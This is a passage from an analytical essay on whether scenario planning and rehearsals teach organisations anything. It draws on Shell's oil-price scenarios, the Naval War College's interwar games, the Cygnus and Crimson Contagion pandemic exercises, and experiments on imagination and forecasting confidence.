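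The managers' request for a forecast was reasonable for some decisions. Before canceling an oil field, a company needs a fairly good idea of how long low prices will last. But cheaper preparations require less foresight. If, for example, the 150 engineers cost $15 million, and their design would save $150 million if the price collapsed and nothing otherwise, the work is worth doing when the chance of a collapse is above 10%. The managers needed to know only whether the chance was clearly above 10%, not the month of the collapse or the exact price.

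The planners had also done some forecasting to choose this exercise. In 1982 Ted Newland, one of the founders of Shell's scenario work, recited "Humpty Dumpty" to the managing directors to describe what was about to happen to OPEC, the cartel of oil exporters. Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani (2005), two of whom worked for Shell as economists, report in *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* that scenarios in both 1982 and 1984 included a sharp drop in the oil price, in one case to $18 by 1986 or 1987. They considered the accuracy of scenarios secondary, but wrote that Shell's record of anticipating major changes had made managers take scenarios more seriously. Planners may therefore need a reputation for anticipating events correctly before people will learn from their scenarios.

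So the case seems to show both learning and a good forecast. The forecast had to get the direction of the price right, because a company that had rehearsed a rise to $45 would probably not have put engineers to work on cheaper platforms. The size of the fall had to be only roughly right. The date in the exercise was very close, but this mattered less, because the design work would still have been useful if the price had fallen a year later.

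Shell's assignment of the engineers is the best evidence of learning, because it was a definite action taken before the price fell. But a cheaper platform also saves money at $28 a barrel, so Shell might have wanted one anyway. The new oil fields are weaker evidence, because companies take years to prepare such projects and a year of discussion is unlikely to explain them fully. The exercise also didn't remove Shell's exposure, because the company had invested heavily in finding and producing oil since 1973. A comparison between Shell companies that took the exercise seriously and those that ignored it would be more informative, but neither de Geus in his lecture nor The Systems Thinker reported one.

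### How fast Shell responded

In his 1990 lecture, de Geus also said that when Shell had to close a factory or change its organization or products, it ordinarily took about 18 months from receiving the signal to carrying out the decision, and sometimes five years or more. The threefold speed-up he reported for teams that explored their options separately therefore implies about six months.

De Geus said that Shell had measured the 18 months, but he did not explain how, and he gave no method for the threefold speed-up. He also did not say how many decisions the figures covered or whether the fast and slow ones were equally difficult.

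The starting point is particularly hard to determine. For the oil price collapse, response time could be measured from Newland's nursery rhyme in 1982, the $15 scenario in 1984 or the first fall in price in December 1985. The choice changes the result by about three years, far more than the improvement de Geus reported.

The speed-up may also come partly from doing some of the work before the signal arrives. A team that used to take 18 months after a signal to work out its options and act on them might now spend 12 months exploring options in advance and 6 months acting after the signal. It would respond three times as fast but do the same amount of work. This could be very valuable in a crisis, but it would not show that anyone learned faster, and the advance work would be wasted if the crisis never came.

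### Methods that did not last

De Geus reported Shell's most informative result, a failure, in *Strategy Reviews as Learning*. The internal consultants' reviews were popular, but when Shell checked two to three years later, their methods were no longer in use.

For each review, the consultants interviewed 15 to 25 people, usually for one to two hours each. They often began by asking which three questions the person would put to the Oracle of Delphi. By about the twelfth interview, they had usually heard nearly everything that people thought the organization needed to do. They also looked for beliefs that nobody questioned, such as the idea that Shell was good only at big business. That belief kept managers from considering small ventures that might grow. Some teams were stuck because half the members wanted to grow the business and the other half wanted to repay its debts. The consultants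 showed them that both aims were desirable, and the team could then discuss how to achieve one after the other.

Shell had hoped that a few prominent successes would spread better planning through the whole group. Conditions were favorable, since teams asked for the reviews and paid for them, and the consultants knew the company. If systematic methods disappeared even there, a short workshop run by outsiders is unlikely to do better. strategy+business reports a similar disappointment. Wack spent his last year at Shell working out how managers could learn to see their situation afresh, and the company based workshops on the result, but they did not take hold. At the thirtieth anniversary of Shell's scenarios in 2002, his former colleague Napier Collyns complained that years of research had given way to three- or four-day workshops, after which people went back to business as usual.

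De Geus did not report how many units Shell checked. The checks looked for methods still in use, so they could have missed insights that managers kept after dropping the method or took with them to another job. But de Geus's argument was about how management teams learn together, and if the people who learned together leave, the new team has to start again.

A rehearsal is worth less if its lessons fade quickly. Suppose a company faces a 10% chance each year of a particular kind of shock. The chance of at least one is about 65% over ten years but only 19% over two. If the lessons fade as quickly as Shell's methods did, most shocks will come too late for the rehearsal to help, and the company will have to keep repeating it. Shell's checks did not establish how quickly such lessons fade, but they make it unsafe to assume that one good exercise will prepare a company for a decade.

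### Disputes over Shell's record

For *Living in the Futures* (2013), Angela Wilkinson and Roland Kupers studied the history of Shell's scenarios and interviewed almost every surviving member of the operation. Wilkinson had worked on the scenario team and Kupers had been a senior executive at Shell, so they had no obvious motive to belittle the operation. Yet they found "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating developments better than other companies, and referred to the "mythology" around the oil crises of the 1970s. They thought scenarios about a particular project or country improved decisions, but the famous global ones helped only indirectly. They reported that Shell came close to closing the operation at least three times and that top managers largely ignored its scenarios in the 1980s.

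That last point fits poorly with the story of the $15 exercise. Both may be true, since managers in the operating companies could have worked seriously on a case while the directors in London and The Hague paid little attention to the scenario books. If so, the exercise shows what some parts of Shell did, but not how the whole company made strategy.

Jefferson is harsher about the people in charge. He wrote that Wack and Newland were incorrigible optimists who paid too little attention to the risk of instability in the Middle East before 1979 and prepared too late for the price collapse that followed. In March 1976, he had a hunch that Iranians would overthrow the Shah, but only one colleague on the scenario team supported him. By contrast, strategy+business lists the 1979 oil shock among the events that scenarios warned Shell about. The disagreement may be partly over what counts as a warning,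 because Shell's book of June 1978 did mention a possible coup in Iran or Saudi Arabia. Jefferson lost these arguments and relied partly on his memory, but readers can check his claims about the scenario books.

He did credit the scenarios with influencing investment, mainly by discouraging it. In 1975 Shell's chemicals planners saw sales recovering and considered a major expansion, but Jefferson persuaded them that customers were only rebuilding their stocks. In 1981 he used a scenario called "Hard Times" to argue successfully against expanding the refineries. In both cases Shell benefited because he predicted weak demand and others believed him, which supports the prediction view.

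Scenarios could also lead to bad investments. One of the 1971 scenarios had coal and nuclear energy growing as oil became more expensive. In 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a new type of reactor. Shell later concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably, and gave up its share in 1981. Jimmy Davidson, the head of planning at the time, recalled that the work of Newland and his colleagues had "resulted directly" in the investments in coal and nuclear power. This is clearer evidence that scenarios changed a large decision than most of the success stories. The planners had correctly expected oil to become more expensive, but they were wrong about how Shell could profit from it.

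Historians also disagree about how much the scenarios mattered. Fosbrook's *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (2017) traced the technique from American nuclear planning to business. According to Turnbull, Fosbrook doubted that Wack's scenarios affected Shell's operations and thought the method's reputation owed more to business schools. Turnbull examined Wack's papers and British government archives and concluded that the scenarios did influence the company, including what it told governments. Shell urged governments to save energy, partly in the hope of discouraging nationalization. A scenario used to persuade can succeed even if it is inaccurate and its authors learn nothing.

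Judging the method by its famous successes also introduces selection bias. By 2013 Shell had produced 34 rounds of global and long-term energy scenarios and updates, but people keep retelling the two from before the price changes of 1973 and 1986. A round usually contained several different futures, so one of them would often resemble what happened. The 1977 round included a "Carter Miracle", in which the American president's moral leadership restored confidence in the world economy. Wack and Newland avoided giving probabilities, which makes it hard to tell a good forecast from a wide spread of guesses. Shell was also large and successful when other companies began copying it, and a company that used scenarios and then collapsed would have attracted fewer imitators.

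In 2004 Shell admitted that it had overstated its oil and gas reserves. O'Reilly's *Intent Is No Guarantee of Learning* points out the irony that Shell was promoting itself at the time as a "learning organization", a company that makes continual learning part of how it works. The scandal is weak evidence against scenarios, because an exercise about future oil prices is not designed to stop people from misreporting the oil a company already has. It is a stronger reason not to take Shell's reputation for learning as proof that its managers faced unwelcome facts.

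## Rehearsals that were followed by the real event

Shell's planners mostly described their own work in hindsight. Navies and health ministries sometimes leave better evidence, because someone writes down what went wrong after an exercise, and historians can compare that record with the war or epidemic that followed. A lesson from an exercise helps only if someone finds it during the exercise, records it where others will see it, and acts on it, and if that action is then useful in the real event. Participants can honestly say they learned a lot even if none of the lessons were recorded where others would see them.

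### How the Naval War College rehearsed a Pacific war

Between 1919 and 1941, officers at the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, spent much of their course playing war games. The largest game of the year lasted a month and usually simulated a war with Japan. In *Winning a Future War*, Friedman (2018) concluded that the games made an enormous and perhaps decisive contribution to the fleet that won the Second World War in the Pacific. The Navy's history office sponsored and published the book, but Friedman also described many ways in which the games were wrong.

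In a strategic game, students first wrote an analysis of what each side could do. The rival commanders then sat in separate rooms and drew their ships' movements on tracing paper. A plotter copied the tracings onto a master chart, and the game director told captains about enemy ships only when the captains could have seen the ships or their smoke. Messages were delayed to allow time for coding and decoding. When the fleets met, the players could move to a game board, where each move represented three minutes of battle and umpires counted damage in hits from a 14-inch gun. Afterward the staff wrote a history of the game and held a debrief, a structured review of what had happened and why.

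The rules ran to 100 pages or more, and the staff revised them every year, partly from the results of real fleet exercises. In the 1923 rules, an aircraft landing on a carrier in daylight had a 1 in 20 chance of crashing, but by 1933 the chance was 1 in 100. A wrong estimate could reverse a result. In 1922 the college calculated that a new arms treaty left the British fleet stronger than the American one, but it had overestimated the muzzle velocity of the main British gun. Friedman found that with a more realistic figure, the British battle line was weaker than the American one.

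### The game that changed the war plan

Until the mid-1930s, the American war plan had the fleet sail straight from Hawaii to the Philippines, which planners called the "through ticket to Manila". On the way it would pass through the Mandates, island chains that Japan had controlled since the First World War. In the big war game of 1933, the American fleet reached a bay in the southern Philippines still stronger than its opponent, but torpedoes had damaged most of its battleships, which needed constant pumping to stay afloat. The nearest American dock that could repair them was at Pearl Harbor. The Japanese side also had damaged battleships, but its home shipyards were within reach, so Japan would end up with the stronger fleet in the region without having won the battle.

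The college's research director, Captain Wilbur van Auken, drew this conclusion, and its president sent the analysis to the Chief of Naval Operations, the head of the Navy. The Naval War College's *Operations Problem IV-1933* (1933) records the play from move 0 to move 44. In 1935 the Army's chief of staff signed a new joint plan that dropped the relief of the Philippines. The Navy now expected to advance in stages and capture islands as bases. The Marines made amphibious assault their main task, and the fleet began to practice landings. From 1943 to 1945, American forces crossed the Pacific in roughly this way, and the Navy towed floating dry docks out to repair damaged ships.

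This lesson passed all four steps, though it is less certain that the game caused the change of plan. In his book, Friedman called it the key game that changed Pacific strategy, but at one point wrote more cautiously that it is hard not to connect the two. In a later essay for the Hoover Institution, he wrote without qualification that the comments on the game caused the Chief of Naval Operations to revise the plan. Some officers had doubted the "through ticket" before 1933, so the game may have strengthened a case they were already making.

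Players also worked out how Japan would fight, although they knew very little about Japanese tactics. Officers assumed that a battle fleet's power grew with the square of the number of its battleships. In the early 1930s Japan had 9 and the United States had 15, a ratio of 81 to 225. Without the three oldest American ships, the ratio was still 81 to 144. But if Japan could put four of the remaining twelve out of action before the main battle, the ratio would favor Japan, 81 to 64. Players on the Japanese side therefore used aircraft, submarines and night torpedo attacks to wear down the American fleet as it sailed west. The real Japanese navy planned to do the same. The players understood why Japan would fight this way, so their practice was useful even though the war did not follow any of the games.

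Some of the lessons were tactical. A student named Roscoe MacFall devised a circular formation that could meet an attack from any direction. His classmate Chester Nimitz persuaded the fleet to adopt it, and it was standard by 1930 and later turned out to suit groups of aircraft carriers. Players also saw both sides lose aircraft at an enormous rate, and before the war the Navy set up programs to train enough replacement pilots. Japan did not, and its carrier force never recovered from losing its experienced pilots.

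### What the games missed

Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, spoke about the value of his Naval War College training in *An Address to Naval War College* (1960). According to the Hoover Institution, he said that so many people had played the war with Japan in so many ways that "nothing that happened during the War was a surprise". Sea History (2020) gives the rest of the remark, "absolutely nothing except the kamikaze tactics", meaning pilots deliberately crashing into ships. It adds that Nimitz was playing to his audience.

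The war brought other surprises. Friedman found no surviving game that included the air attack on Pearl Harbor. The college taught players to weigh likely gains against likely losses, and by that standard the raid was too risky. Players also did not expect to fight around Guadalcanal to defend Australia, or foresee how radar would help fighters protect a carrier. They assumed that a blockaded Japan would agree to peace terms, so the games did not show how the war might end.

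The U.S. Naval Institute's *The Wrong Conclusions* attributes the failure to consider Japan's opening moves to groupthink "at best, and racism at worst". Friedman's evidence about the games points away from racism. Under the rules, Japanese crews were as well trained as American ones and had aircraft just as good. But this made the simulated Japanese in effect Americans with a different fleet, so nobody in the game rooms had to ask what a government in Tokyo might risk that an American officer would not.

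The lesson about pilots may have misled American commanders later. Because their own navy could replace its lost pilots, they assumed that Japan's could too. In June 1944, American fighters shot down most of a large Japanese carrier force's aircraft, but most of the carriers escaped, and the Americans still considered them dangerous. That October, during the landing at Leyte Gulf in the Philippines, Admiral William Halsey took his ships north to attack the carriers. They had few capable pilots left and were there as bait, and Halsey's move left the invasion shipping exposed to Japanese battleships. Friedman thought the same assumption explained why nobody foresaw the kamikazes. Japan adopted suicide attacks when it had too few skilled pilots for anything else, and American officers, who knew how many pilots their own navy was training, found such a shortage hard to imagine.

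The Navy failed to act on the danger of night fighting, even though players in its war games had often faced massed torpedo attacks in the dark. The games' rules simulated night combat poorly, and the Navy held few night exercises at sea because they were dangerous and accidents would have been politically unacceptable. Its ships then suffered badly in night battles in the Solomon Islands in 1942 and 1943.

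Nimitz's remark is also less impressive than it sounds, because with enough games, someone will have played almost anything. Suppose each game has a 2% chance of including a certain kind of event. Over 100 games, the chance that at least one includes it is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, or about 87%.

An officer who played in ten of the games had only an 18% chance of encountering the event in any of them. The war planners in Washington were better placed than any one student because they received reports of the games over many years.

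Historians disagree about whether the games mattered as predictions or as training. Jon Scott Logel, a professor in the college's war gaming department, argues in a Hoover Institution essay that they succeeded by developing "habits of mind", not as tools for prediction. He compares this with Eisenhower's saying about plans. Another Hoover essay calls Nimitz's quotation part of a myth and argues that Navy leaders often dismissed the games, which mainly influenced a generation of officers. The training view fits much of the evidence, since commanders such as Raymond Spruance, who was not an aviator, learned at Newport how to use aircraft. But it does not fit the 1933 game, which was valuable because it correctly predicted what would happen to a particular plan, with details such as how many battleships would need a dry dock in Mindanao that no one could have worked out from good habits of mind.

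### Exercise Cygnus

Britain held its largest pandemic exercise of the period, Exercise Cygnus, from October 18 to 20, 2016. More than 950 people took part, from 13 government departments, the health services, the devolved governments, eight local emergency-planning partnerships and six prisons. Where possible, they worked from their usual offices, using email, phone and real meetings. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020) identifies the invented disease as H2N2 influenza. In the scenario, it could infect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The exercise began in the seventh week of the fictional response, when the government had ordered a vaccine but had not yet received it.

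The organizers judged British preparedness "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic" in Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), the full report of the exercise. The national strategy of 2011 referred to some organizations that no longer existed. Some participants arrived without plans, and others relied on colleagues' memories of the 2009 swine flu. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local officials doubted that social care could cope. Participants guessed how the public would react to measures such as mass burials, and the exercise had no live news coverage to test their guesses.

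The report grouped 22 lessons under four headings. Britain needed a concept of operations (a single overview of who would do what), emergency legislation, a better understanding of how the public would react, and the capacity to move staff and resources to where demand was greatest. The organizers had recorded the lessons by July 2017, but the lessons didn't reach everyone who needed them. The public inquiry into the pandemic heard that Whitehall had kept them secret from local government, according to Peters, in *Lloyd*, a news report for local-government managers.

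The government acted on some of the lessons. It drafted a Pandemic Influenza Bill, which gave ministers proposals they could quickly adapt for the coronavirus legislation, according to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 20th October 2020* (2020). So one lesson passed all four steps, even though Cygnus had rehearsed a different virus. Another lesson concerned the health service's ability to expand primary care, such as family doctors' practices, which Cygnus had not covered. A document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) shows that the response included a further exercise, Pica, in September 2018. Pica may have been useful, but it could not by itself increase the number of doctors.

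The concept of operations, the first item on the list, was still unfinished after the first wave. A government progress document, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published in part and dates to June 26, 2020, discusses what the concept would contain "when taken forward". Yet the Department of Health and Social Care's *Annex A* (2020), updated that November, states that actions on all 22 recommendations "have been taken forward". Both statements could be true, since a department can take an action forward without finishing it. The later one therefore doesn't show how many lessons were in use when the virus arrived.

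### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services ran a similar exercise, Crimson Contagion, which ended in August 2019. In the scenario, travelers brought an H7N9 influenza from China to Chicago, and it killed 586,000 Americans. Officials from 19 federal departments and agencies and 12 states took part, as did local health departments, hospitals and companies. The department's draft report of October 2019 recorded too little money for the response, too few American factories able to make protective equipment, and confusion over which federal agency was in charge.

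This scenario was closer to the real event than that of Cygnus, because a respiratory virus did spread from China within months. But the first reports from Wuhan came at the end of December, so officials had only two or three months after the draft to act on it, which was long enough to agree who was in charge but not to build a mask factory. The organizers correctly identified and recorded the shortages, but too late for most of the remedies. A less accurate exercise held in 2015 might have done more good.

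### The wrong pandemic

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024) concludes that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic and that its planning for influenza was inadequate for the disease that struck. The Independent's *Government's 'fatal strategic flaws' in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths* reports that the Inquiry criticized officials for planning only for influenza and ignoring other pathogens such as coronaviruses. The Inquiry also found that better preparation might have reduced deaths and economic damage.

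The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024) also criticized the failure to act, and its chapter on learning from experience ends with a section called "A lack of action". NHS Providers' *UK Covid-19 public inquiry* (2024), a summary for hospital leaders, lists a failure to learn fully from past exercises and too little attention to a system for testing, contact tracing and isolation.

These are different failures. If Britain's main mistake was to prepare for influenza, it needed a better forecast, or at least a wider range of scenarios. A better forecast would have helped less if the main mistake was to leave known weaknesses unfixed, because it would only have made the list of unfinished tasks more relevant. Leaving the gaps in social care and joint planning would have done harm in almost any severe pandemic.

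But Cygnus could not have produced a lesson about testing and tracing, because its designers had left the subject out. The Department of Health and Social Care stated that they had not intended it to identify ways "to prevent widespread transmission". The choice of starting point may have done as much harm as the choice of virus, since participants in an influenza exercise set in the first week of an outbreak could have considered how to stop the spread, while those in a coronavirus exercise set in the seventh week might well not have.

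The Inquiry's recommendations deal mainly with recording lessons from exercises and acting on them. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that the Inquiry wants a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, with published results and an action plan within six months. Publication would make it harder to withhold lessons from local government or to report a task as finished when it has only been started, but it would not help with questions the organizers never asked.

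### How close the rehearsal has to be

The naval games are a partial answer to the problem in Eisenhower's story about the staff college's maps, because the students at Newport also fought imaginary wars against Britain and could learn from them some of what they needed for a war in the Pacific. MacFall's circular formation may have had its first trial in one of these games, in November 1922, and it later worked in the Pacific. In three annual games, the American side tried to use a base on the West African coast to cut off British trade. Players found it very hard to set up and supply such a base without others along the way, and the same was true of a base in the Philippines.

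Even so, the war plan changed only after a game that used the actual plan, distances and docks. A general lesson about distant bases was apparently not enough to make the Navy give up the "through ticket". The pandemic cases look similar. A law that relaxes the rules on hospitals is useful against many diseases, so Britain could prepare one by rehearsing influenza. Decisions about how to stop an infection depend more on how it spreads and how soon people show symptoms, so rehearsals for those decisions have to use a disease more like the real one.

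None of these cases has a proper comparison group. When the United States entered the war, all but one of its admirals had attended the Naval War College, so historians cannot compare admirals who had played the games with a similar group who had not. In his Hoover essay, Friedman compared navies instead. He noted that British officers at the equivalent college heard one lecture on naval aviation and played one game, and that Britain's naval air record was mostly undistinguished. But the two navies also differed in industry and geography. Friedman called the American navy fortunate because its route ran through Japanese-held islands, which forced it to think about constant air attack, while the British expected a fairly quiet voyage to Singapore. American shipyards also had a head start from a huge building program that Congress approved in 1940, after France fell. The games may have sped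 up victory or reduced losses, but nobody can say by how much.

A rough comparison is possible for Cygnus. Only eight of the local partnerships took part, so researchers could check whether those areas coped better in 2020 than areas that did not. They would have to account for existing differences, because the eight were not chosen at random and most had already revised and practiced their influenza plans in the months before the exercise.

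## What experiments show about imagining futures and getting feedback

Psychologists can test the effect of a scenario by giving it to one group of people and not to another, whereas nobody can rerun the Pacific war without the Newport war games. Some of their experiments study imagining the future, and others study learning from results. Most of those on imagining the future test whether people's beliefs or choices change, but few test whether the change is an improvement, which is what a planner needs to know.

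### Imagining an outcome makes it seem likelier

Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, had 97 undergraduates imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Students who imagined Carter winning then gave him a better chance of victory than did those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won a championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's record did not differ.

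Carroll asked some students to explain the outcome as well as imagine it. Adding an explanation made no difference, so imagining the outcome seems to have been enough. Carroll attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge an event likely if it comes to mind easily.

Koehler's review of such experiments, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), gives another explanation. To imagine or explain an outcome, people temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it fits what they know. This changes how they see the problem, which evidence they look for and how they weigh it, so they consider other outcomes less. If that is right, any task that requires people to treat a possibility as true will make them more confident in it.

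De Geus's planners gave Shell's managers this kind of task by asking them to assume that the oil price had already fallen. The exercise probably made a fall seem more likely to the managers, even if they learned nothing new about the oil market. This would have helped them, since the price did fall. But an exercise about a rise to $45 would presumably have made a rise seem more likely too.

Repetition strengthens the effect, at least for some events. Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Get Real*, asked 30 students to list familiar people, places and objects, which the researchers combined at random. Each student used the combinations to imagine 90 events that could happen in the next five years, divided equally into positive, negative and neutral events. The next day, the students imagined half of the events once and the other half four times, for 12.5 seconds each time. They then rated how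 plausible each event was on a scale from 1 to 5.

The students gave positive events an average plausibility rating of 2.47 if they had imagined them once that day and 2.81 if they had imagined them four times. For negative events, the average rose from 2.27 to 2.77. These effects are fairly large, at 0.72 and 0.89 standard deviations of the change from person to person. Ratings of neutral events barely changed. The students whose plausibility ratings rose most also tended to report the largest increases in detail, ease of imagining and especially emotional arousal. Szpunar and Schacter cautioned that these correlations do not show what caused the increase in plausibility.

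People may also give unlikely events extra weight in decisions. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, a paper in *Psychological Science*, describes two experiments in which mock jurors read about a murder case with a DNA match. The jurors took the defendant's claim of coincidence more seriously when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would match.

These experiments don't prove that imagining makes people less accurate. Carter won the election, so the students who had imagined that result made the better prediction, but only because Carroll had happened to assign them the right candidate. Szpunar and Schacter's students rated emotional events less plausible than neutral ones at first, but about equally plausible after four repetitions. Nobody checked which events happened, so the first ratings may have been too low. The experiments do show that confidence can rise without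 any new evidence, so someone who has spent a long time on a scenario can't treat their growing confidence in it as evidence that it is right.

### Why detail is persuasive

A detailed story can't be more likely than any one of its parts. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the oil price will double next year. The chance that a war closes a shipping route and the price doubles is at most 10%, and it is lower if the price could double for any other reason.

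In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, an error called the conjunction fallacy. Professional forecasters made it too. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations, and another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, probably because the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

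This is awkward for scenario writers, because a scenario needs causes and details to be useful for rehearsal. Unlike a bare forecast, a good scenario explains why each step would happen, so it may seem more likely as it gets longer, even though its actual probability goes down.

The decision scientist Paul Schoemaker (1993) suggested in *Multiple Scenario Development* that scenarios use one set of biases, such as the conjunction fallacy, to counteract another, such as overconfidence. If managers are too sure that current trends will continue, a few vivid stories about other futures may make them less sure. This could work, but only if the managers are overconfident and the stories move them by about the right amount. Planners who don't ask for probabilities can't tell whether they have corrected the managers' error or replaced it with a new one.

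Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who collected forecasts from political experts for about two decades, found that scenario exercises could overcorrect. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he described how experts who worked through many possible futures for a country tended to give too many of them too much probability, so that their estimates for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. The experts he called "foxes", who drew on many ideas and usually forecast better, were more prone to this than the "hedgehogs", who relied on one big idea, because their openness made each scenario easier to believe.

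An invented example shows how this changes a forecast. An expert thinks a government has a 60% chance of surviving and a 40% chance of falling. She then works through four ways it could fall, finds each believable, and gives them probabilities of 25%, 20%, 15% and 15%. With the original 60%, these add up to 135%. If she scales everything down to total 100%, her estimate of the chance that it falls becomes 75/135, or about 56%. She now expects the government to fall, although she has learned nothing new about the country.

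In a related technique, planners imagine that their project has already failed and list the reasons. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington tested the idea behind it in *Back to the Future* (1989). People gave longer and more concrete explanations for an event when they treated it as certain. Whether the event was in the past or the future made little difference by itself. This fits Koehler's explanation, since assuming something is true may help people think of reasons for it and also make them believe it more. A longer list of possible causes helps a team looking for weak points, but the experiments did not test whether the reasons were correct.

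### Scenario planning and confidence

A scenario exercise usually involves several futures, partly to keep people from focusing on just one. If this works, people should become less sure of their forecasts. The early experiments gave conflicting results on whether this happens.

Schoemaker asked MBA students for forecasts about strategic issues they chose themselves, such as a company's profit margin or market share. For each one they gave a best guess and a range they thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value. After using scenarios they gave wider ranges, so they had become less confident. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) asked psychology undergraduates to forecast things like Chicago's murder rate and the world's population five decades ahead. Students who had read one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group who had read none.

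Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, pointed out two differences that may explain the conflict. Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group, while Schoemaker did not, and Schoemaker's students knew more about what they were forecasting.

Wider ranges are not necessarily better. If a manager's 90% ranges contain the true value only half the time, the manager is overconfident and should widen them. If they already contain it 95% of the time, widening them makes them less informative for no gain. Nobody can tell which case applies until the true values are known, and some of those in Kuhn and Sniezek's study will not be known until the 2040s.

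Phadnis and colleagues ran their own studies with people who had relevant experience, including owners of freight companies, transportation executives and government planners. The researchers held one-day workshops at American transportation agencies that had to choose investments for the next 30 years, such as highways, rail lines and ports. A few days before the workshop, each participant said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of three or four scenarios, with a similar mix of people in each.

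Participants read their scenario at home. At the workshop, they watched a video about it and discussed what it would mean for the region. Each person divided 100 points, in the form of poker chips, among the investments and vetoed one to three that would be wasteful in that scenario. They then answered the original questions again. After lunch, the groups presented their conclusions to one another, and everyone answered the questions a third time.

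Many individual judgments changed, but average confidence barely changed. At a state transportation department, participants changed their recommendation or their confidence in 189 of 343 cases, or 55%. At an ocean port, they did so in 198 of 285 cases, but their average confidence was 81.1% before the workshop and 81.4% after it. So if these experts were overconfident to begin with, the workshops did not correct that overall. There was no control group because the agencies wanted every participant's advice, so some of the changes may have happened just because people answered the same questions twice.

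The wording of the task may also matter. In standard scenario planning, people describe extreme but "plausible" outcomes, on the theory that this broadens their thinking more than describing probable ones. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested this with 264 degree holders recruited online. Participants studied diagrams of what drives COVID-19 deaths in England and house prices in the UK. They then gave a high and a low value that would be "probable", "plausible" or "surprising", depending on their group, six months to a year later.

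"Plausible" and "probable" produced similar answers. The gap between the high and low values was slightly wider with "plausible" for house prices, by 0.27 standard deviations, and not significantly different for COVID-19 deaths. "Surprising" had a clearer effect, widening the gap compared with "plausible" by 0.66 standard deviations for house prices and 0.29 for deaths. The average gap for house prices was £174,000 to £213,000 with "surprising" and £83,000 to £100,000 with "plausible", depending on how complex the diagram was.

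This is useful advice for workshop organizers who want people to consider extremes, but it isn't evidence that the participants learned anything. They had to name surprising numbers, so they named more extreme ones. A few people may also have strongly influenced the COVID-19 result. In one group the average gap was about 40,000 deaths a month, with a standard deviation of about 124,000.

### Scenario planning and choices

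Even if scenarios don't make people's confidence more accurate, they might lead to better choices. In the port workshop, participants' views of an investment tended to shift toward how useful their group thought it would be in its scenario. When the group considered an investment useful, 63% of the changes in judgment were favorable, compared with 47% of changes across all investments. When the group considered it wasteful, 69% of the changes were unfavorable, compared with 53% overall.

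This could be learning, and Phadnis and colleagues thought that a scenario may help experts use what they already know to find new reasons for or against a project. But the researchers assigned the scenarios at random, so receiving one was no evidence of how likely it was. In the second round, they asked what the agency should actually do, not what it should do if the scenario came true. An expert who now favored a rail line because it would be useful in the assigned scenario may have given that scenario too much weight, much as Carroll's students did with Carter. The same people's votes also determined which investments counted as useful, so the measurement is partly circular.

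Experts at the port changed 37% of the judgments they had been certain about, compared with 71% of all judgments. Some of this difference comes from how change was measured, because someone already certain that a project is good can't become more favorable to it. But scenarios may also have the least influence on the people whose confidence most needs testing.

Seeing several scenarios made people prefer more flexibility. Before and after a scenario workshop, 27 experts at a federal agency chose among four ways of funding each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. The least flexible option, committing to specific projects, fell from 65% of their choices to 50%. The researchers reported this change as highly significant, but they treated the 351 pairs of answers as independent even though only 27 people gave them, so the result is less certain than reported.

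In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), Gong, Lempert and colleagues asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, using a decision tool that presented the uncertainty either as scenarios or as a forecast. Both groups explored the options in much the same way. But participants given scenarios more often chose robust strategies, which do reasonably well across the whole range of possible futures, apparently because these participants paid more attention to the worst cases.

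Whether a robust strategy is the better choice depends partly on the forecast. Suppose it earns $60 million whether or not fish stocks recover, while a riskier strategy earns $100 million if they recover and nothing if they don't. The robust strategy earns more on average only if the chance of recovery is below 60%, though a manager who could not survive earning nothing might prefer it anyway. Scenarios seem to make people more cautious, but if recovery is 90% likely and the manager can afford a bad year, drawing attention to the worst case can lead to a worse decision.

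Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, studied 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced the framing bias, in which people choose differently depending on whether the same options are described as gains or losses. This is a real improvement, since the description should not change the choice. Scenario planning also improved decision quality more than traditional strategy tools did, but this result is weaker because, according to Phadnis and colleagues, the students rated the quality of their own decisions.

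In *Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024), people played a business game with several rounds in which they had to change strategy to succeed. Players who had imagined different futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and therefore more likely to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped players less if they had been very successful with the old strategy. De Geus worried about this situation, in which a company waits for the market to return to normal.

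This is probably the best experimental evidence for planning as learning, because the researchers measured what players did, and the change in their behavior helped them. But the game always rewarded switching strategies, so anything that made players more likely to switch would have seemed useful. A fairer test would include games in which the old strategy is still the best one, to see whether scenario planning helps people recognize when to switch and when not to.

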